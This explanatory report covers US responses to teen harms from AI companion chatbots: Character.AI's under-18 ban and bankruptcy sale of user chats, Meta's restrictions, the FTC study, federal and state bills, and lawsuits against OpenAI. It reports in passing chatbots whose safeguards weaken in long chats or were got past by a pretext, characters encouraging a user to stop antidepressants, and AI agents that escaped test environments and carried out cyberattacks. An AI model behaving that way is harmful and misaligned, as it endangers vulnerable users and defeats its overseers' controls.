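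Many teenagers may have registered as adults. Under 10 per cent of the platform's 20 million monthly users had said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, but Futurism described the user base as largely minors. If Futurism is roughly right, most of the teenagers were registered as adults, and the ban affects them only if the model identifies them as minors.

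Later evidence is stronger on what a teenager would find after getting past the age check. The Consumer Federation of America reported that guardrails weakened over longer conversations, and that two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) put 5,000 questions to 16 popular platforms and found "a critical safety deficit". Neither study measured how many under-18s still get into open-ended chat. Measuring that would require a test like the one the Youth AI Safety Institute ran on ChatGPT accounts registered to adults. Character.AI's terms of service may discourage such tests. Torney told senators that posing as a teenager technically breaks those terms.

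### Teenagers who were already attached

Jain, the families' lawyer, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the possible psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on its chatbots. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, she said the changes were minimal and left the incentives behind the design in place, for adults as well.

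Some teenagers took it badly. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who "cried over it for days" and another who had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. These are a few of the most attached users, so their accounts can't show how common the distress was or how long it lasted, but they suggest that Jain's worry was reasonable.

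Character.AI responded by phasing the change in over four weeks and offering its other features. It also apologised, and told its under-18 users in a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* that it did not take the step "lightly". But Anand told reporters that it "wasn't a very hard decision", and said a backlash would not reverse it.

The law firm CMS reports that after the ban, several smaller developers set up services to attract the displaced teenagers and advertised on social media. Given what Wei and colleagues found across the industry, some of those teenagers may have moved to chatbots that were no safer.

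### The bankruptcy and the users' chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and blamed high development costs. The assets for sale included the app, the AI models, and the users' accounts and chats.

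In late November, 42 attorneys general (from 41 states and the District of Columbia) objected to the planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats came with IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. The attorneys general said that Character.AI had told users it would never sell their personal information. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, had already found that the company's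 model contract left out all nine conditions an earlier coalition had set.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as lead bidder on 14 November, the day after the LLC was formed. An investment fund, Octave Fund I, owns the LLC.

On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, and said the chats would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts. It added that no under-18 accounts, "or their associated data", would go to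 Smirks and Pangs.

That commitment answers much of the objection, but it relies on the same age checks as the ban. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the model failed to detect it, the company would treat the account as an adult's and transfer it. The wording also leaves unclear what happens to chats that a user wrote at 16 and still has on an account at 18.

The sale also includes Character.AI's models, which the company's own documentation says it trains on users' interactions. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that models can retain personal information from their training data, so withholding or deleting the chats might not keep that information from the buyer. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made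 companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Nobody outside the company has established which minors' chats, if any, were used to train the models for sale.

The court had not approved the sale of Character.AI as of 6 December 2026, although several headlines describe the company as sold. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, notes that a hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the deals go through. The company expects to complete them around 31 December. If they close on the announced terms, registered under-18s will lose their accounts, including the stories and old chats that the 2025 ban had left them. That would bring the platform closer to what Garcia asked for, unless the new owner lets teenagers sign up again.

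### Meta

Meta was under pressure before the hearing over its leaked guidelines on romantic chats with children. It told Fortune that the examples in press reports were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In August 2025, Brazilian authorities gave the company 72 hours to take down sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*.

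At the end of that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to engage in romantic conversations with them. It also said it would limit which characters teenagers could use. About two weeks later, Torney's researchers were still getting harmful replies from Meta's chatbots.

In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, which are separate from Meta AI, its general assistant. Nolan reports that parents would be able to block all or some characters and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed with AI. Meta planned to introduce the controls in early 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In January 2026 it said that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The suspension required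 no action from parents, and it also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta classified as teenagers using age prediction.

At the hearing, however, Torney had complained that parents could not turn off Meta AI. Neither the October controls nor the January suspension let them do so, and Meta kept the assistant available to teenagers. The poor results in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests also came mainly from the assistant. Those tests predate both measures, so they can't show how the assistant behaves now.

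## What the FTC, Congress and the courts have done

Character.AI and Meta restricted teenagers' access voluntarily, and they can lift those restrictions unless a law, a regulator's order or a court judgment makes them binding. By December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that grew out of the hearing, no jury had ruled on the families' claims, and most of the binding rules had come from the states.

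### The FTC's study

On 11 September 2025, five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. A 6(b) order is a compulsory demand for information that the agency issues for a study rather than to enforce a specific law. According to the FTC's announcement, the companies had to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do with personal information from chats. They also had to explain how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce their own age limits.

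The answers could fill gaps the hearing left. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations but had not said how often this happened. Hawley had accused the companies of deliberately hooking children, and their internal records on engagement would be better evidence for or against that than anything the witnesses had.

DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's guide to the inquiry, explains the procedure. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel an order, and the FTC can go to federal court if a company does not comply. Staff then study the answers and usually write a report, often with recommendations. The FTC does not use the answers for law enforcement, and it cannot fine a company, require product changes or compensate families through the study itself. It can use the study to decide where to investigate next, a possibility Commissioner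 Mark Meador left open in a statement issued with the orders.

The FTC's announcement gives no deadline. Orders of this kind typically allow 45 days for a response, with extensions, but DLA Piper notes that a report often takes years. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. When a report comes, parts of it may be out of date, because answers written in autumn 2025 would describe Character.AI before or during its ban on open-ended chat, and ChatGPT before it had age prediction.

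The FTC also has an investigation of AI companies that is separate from its chatbot study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. It concerns the risks that AI poses to consumers in general, and it followed reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the chatbot study. The investigation could lead to enforcement, but it doesn't mean that the FTC has found anything about chatbots and teenagers.

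### Hawley's document demands

Two days after the hearing, Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, asking for all their communications about chatbot policies by 17 October 2025. He offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for sensitive material. The letters carried political pressure but, unlike subpoenas, no direct legal penalty for refusing.

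The letters, as published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, also say that over 70 per cent of American children "are now using AI chatbots". This appears to overstate the Common Sense Media survey's findings even more than claims at the hearing did, since the survey covered only teenagers.

It is unclear what the companies handed over. Hawley's next major step was a bill. When it cleared committee in April 2026, his office's announcement mentioned the parents who came to watch but no company documents.

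### Two bills, neither of them law

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue for product liability when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold.

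The bill's details would help families in some ways. A court could treat a breach of a safety law as a defect, and in some incidents a jury could infer a defect from what happened. The bill also presumes that a risk is probably not obvious to someone under 18, which would make it harder for a company to argue that a teenager should have recognized it. But a family would still have to show that the product was more likely than not a proximate cause of the harm (roughly, a direct enough cause for the law to count), and the hearing's evidence was weakest on that point.

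In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake Andersson says the AI LEAD Act would set minimum protections and override state law only where the two conflict. Two more senators cosponsored it in March 2026, but the last formal action listed in WTFVote's record of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025, got further. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from the senator's office, says the bill would ban companies from providing companion chatbots to minors. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves.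 The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The full Senate had not voted on it by 29 June, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticised it in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and appears not to have voted on it since.

It is unclear whether the GUARD Act's ban would cover ChatGPT. Hawley's office describes the banned chatbots as ones that simulate personal relationships or emotional interactions, which fits Character.AI. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for tasks. ITIF reads the bill as reaching any chatbot designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support, which could also cover ChatGPT. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the ban would not apply to the product Adam Raine used, although the criminal penalties might still apply.

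Other bills have moved ahead of both. The House passed a package of child-safety measures on 29 June 2026. *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan compromise. Its main bill, the KIDS Act, would require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own.

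The CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, has also passed a Senate committee. It would let parents set time limits and privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Congress is therefore considering at least three approaches: a ban, a right to sue, and parental controls with reminders. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills (2026) listed only one as enacted by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent and predates the hearing.

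### State laws

States moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) four weeks after the hearing, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

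Families can enforce SB 243 themselves, because it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation (California Legislature, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). That sets a minimum for damages, whereas Character.AI's terms of use limit what the company owes. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died before the law existed. A company could comply with the law by having the required procedure and giving the required reminders, even if its chatbot became a teenager's closest confidant.

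Gluck and Fryc counted 16 chatbot laws enacted in 15 states by August 2026. Washington's restricts excessive flattery, and several of the laws require hourly reminders for minors. In September, Newsom signed another set of bills, including one that limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). By November, the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes Gluck and Fryc's tracker, put the number of chatbot bills introduced that year at nearly 126, in 37 states.

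The companies have tried to shape these laws as well as comply with them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies want the rules to exempt some of their key products. As with the GUARD Act, an exemption for general-purpose assistants would matter more to many families than how many duties the law imposes, because teenagers confide in those assistants too.

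### Product, service or speech

Garcia and the Raines sued before Newsom signed SB 243, and their cases rely on older, more general law. They also depend on how a court classifies a chatbot's reply. If the reply is part of a product, product liability can make the company pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. If it is a service, the family generally has to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. If it is protected speech, the First Amendment may block a claim about what the chatbot said, however careless the company was.

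The speech argument has precedents. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claims, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot resembles both the book and the charts. Its output is prose, but the company also decides what it remembers, whether it poses as a person, who can use it and what happens when a user mentions suicide.

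In the best-known early ruling, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Character Technologies had argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why text strung together by a language model should count. She allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

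Some of Garcia's complaints clearly concern the chatbot's design, such as the weak age check and the lack of any way to alert an adult. The character's last message to Sewell is much harder to classify. Developers shape a chatbot's replies largely through training, so its design and what it says are partly the same thing. A company will argue that a harmful message is expression, and a family will argue that it was the foreseeable result of how the company trained the model. Conway did not have to settle this to let the case proceed, and her ruling does not bind other judges because hers was a trial court.

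Companies could also use Section 230 as a defence. This 1996 federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is hard to apply to chatbots because the company's own model writes the replies.

### Settlements, and the cases against OpenAI

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told the courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and Garcia's ended the chance that an appeals court would review Conway's reasoning. At a trial, jurors would probably also have seen Sewell's final messages, which Character.AI had classed as trade secrets.

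The main test is therefore now the litigation against OpenAI in the California courts. The Raines sued in San Francisco Superior Court, claiming among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. No verdict in *Raine v. OpenAI* had been reported by early December 2026, so the disputes over Adam's chats, including who suggested the pretext that got past the safeguards, remain unresolved.

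Many similar suits have followed. California has grouped some of them in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in which one judge manages cases that raise common questions. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same legal points in several courts, but it isn't a class action, and each plaintiff still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm in their case. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on 1 December.

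Lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings cases against technology companies, filed four more suits with co-counsel on 14 October and expect them to join the others. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes one as a case of negligence resulting in death, brought by Charbel Habib of Lebanon over his 15-year-old son, Mathias. Habib blames ChatGPT's philosophical discussions and told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Like the Raines' count of mentions of suicide, this count is little evidence of whether the replies were harmful. The case may be hard to argue on a product theory, because a complaint about philosophy is closer to a complaint about ideas than one about a missing age check.

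On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI had no basis for telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe. One example is the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI gave its app; Jane Doe made a similar complaint about Character.AI. The states also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The suits also cover harms that aren't specific to teenagers, including bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

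The states' approach avoids two difficulties the families face. First, the states are challenging OpenAI's own claims about its product. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, so a court can decide the main charge without ruling on whether a chatbot's replies are speech. Second, a state generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that the company misled consumers. However, such suits usually end in penalties paid to the state or orders to change business practices, which do not compensate the families. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts could now reach different conclusions. No court has yet found the allegations proved.

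### The argument over age checks and bans

Garcia wanted companies to keep under-18s off chatbots, and the GUARD Act would require much of that. ITIF, whose supporters have included large technology companies, makes the fullest case against the bill. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent child suicides show "a clear need" for regulation but opposes the kind the bill proposes.

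ITIF objects to age verification because teenagers can get round the easy methods, while the accurate ones, such as identity checks, make every adult give up some privacy to talk to a chatbot. It also objects that bans would stop young people from using companion chatbots for tutoring or to practise social skills. ITIF adds that the GUARD Act has no provision for parental consent and treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike. It says most young people use these chatbots as a tool and don't mistake them for friends. That may be true of most, but about one in three teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had used them for social interaction or relationships.

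ITIF also expects the ban to fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups also find the wording too broad. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on comparable laws, striking down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011 and upholding a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites in 2025. The Texas law covered material that minors have no constitutional right to see, whereas much of the conversation with a companion chatbot is harmless. If courts treat chatbot output as speech, the GUARD Act and some of the families' claims will be harder to defend.

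Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead of age checks. A parent would mark a child's device once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block the child from that content. Nobody would need to upload an identity document. Ambrose also favours better parental controls, more research, and standards for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

Supporters of the GUARD Act mainly answer that companies have had their chance. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who helped write the bill, said he was "done with 'trust us'" in remarks published by his office. Hawley called the bill a "targeted, tailored effort", and the trade publication PYMNTS reports that it would require age verification that preserves privacy. K-12 Dive, which covers schools, reports that youth mental health organisations also want teenagers kept away from companion chatbots.

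Blumenthal's point is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but ITIF is asking for more than that, and his argument doesn't address its worry about circumvention. The tests of ChatGPT support that worry, since supposed 13-year-olds on accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version throughout. Yet ITIF's preferred remedy, a child flag, has a similar weakness. It would stop a child from getting around restrictions by registering a second account on the same device, but only if a parent had turned it on, and it would block only content already classed as unsuitable. Jane Doe's parental controls, for example, did not keep her son off an app rated suitable for his age.

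A ban protects teenagers who can't get past the age check, even if their parents aren't paying attention, but does nothing for those who can. Parental controls let teenagers keep the benefits that ITIF describes, but they depend on parents knowing what their children use, and most parents in the survey Torney cited did not. Neither remedy makes the chatbot itself safer for teenagers who still use it, so both would need to be paired with standards for how it responds to a suicidal user, which Ambrose also supports.
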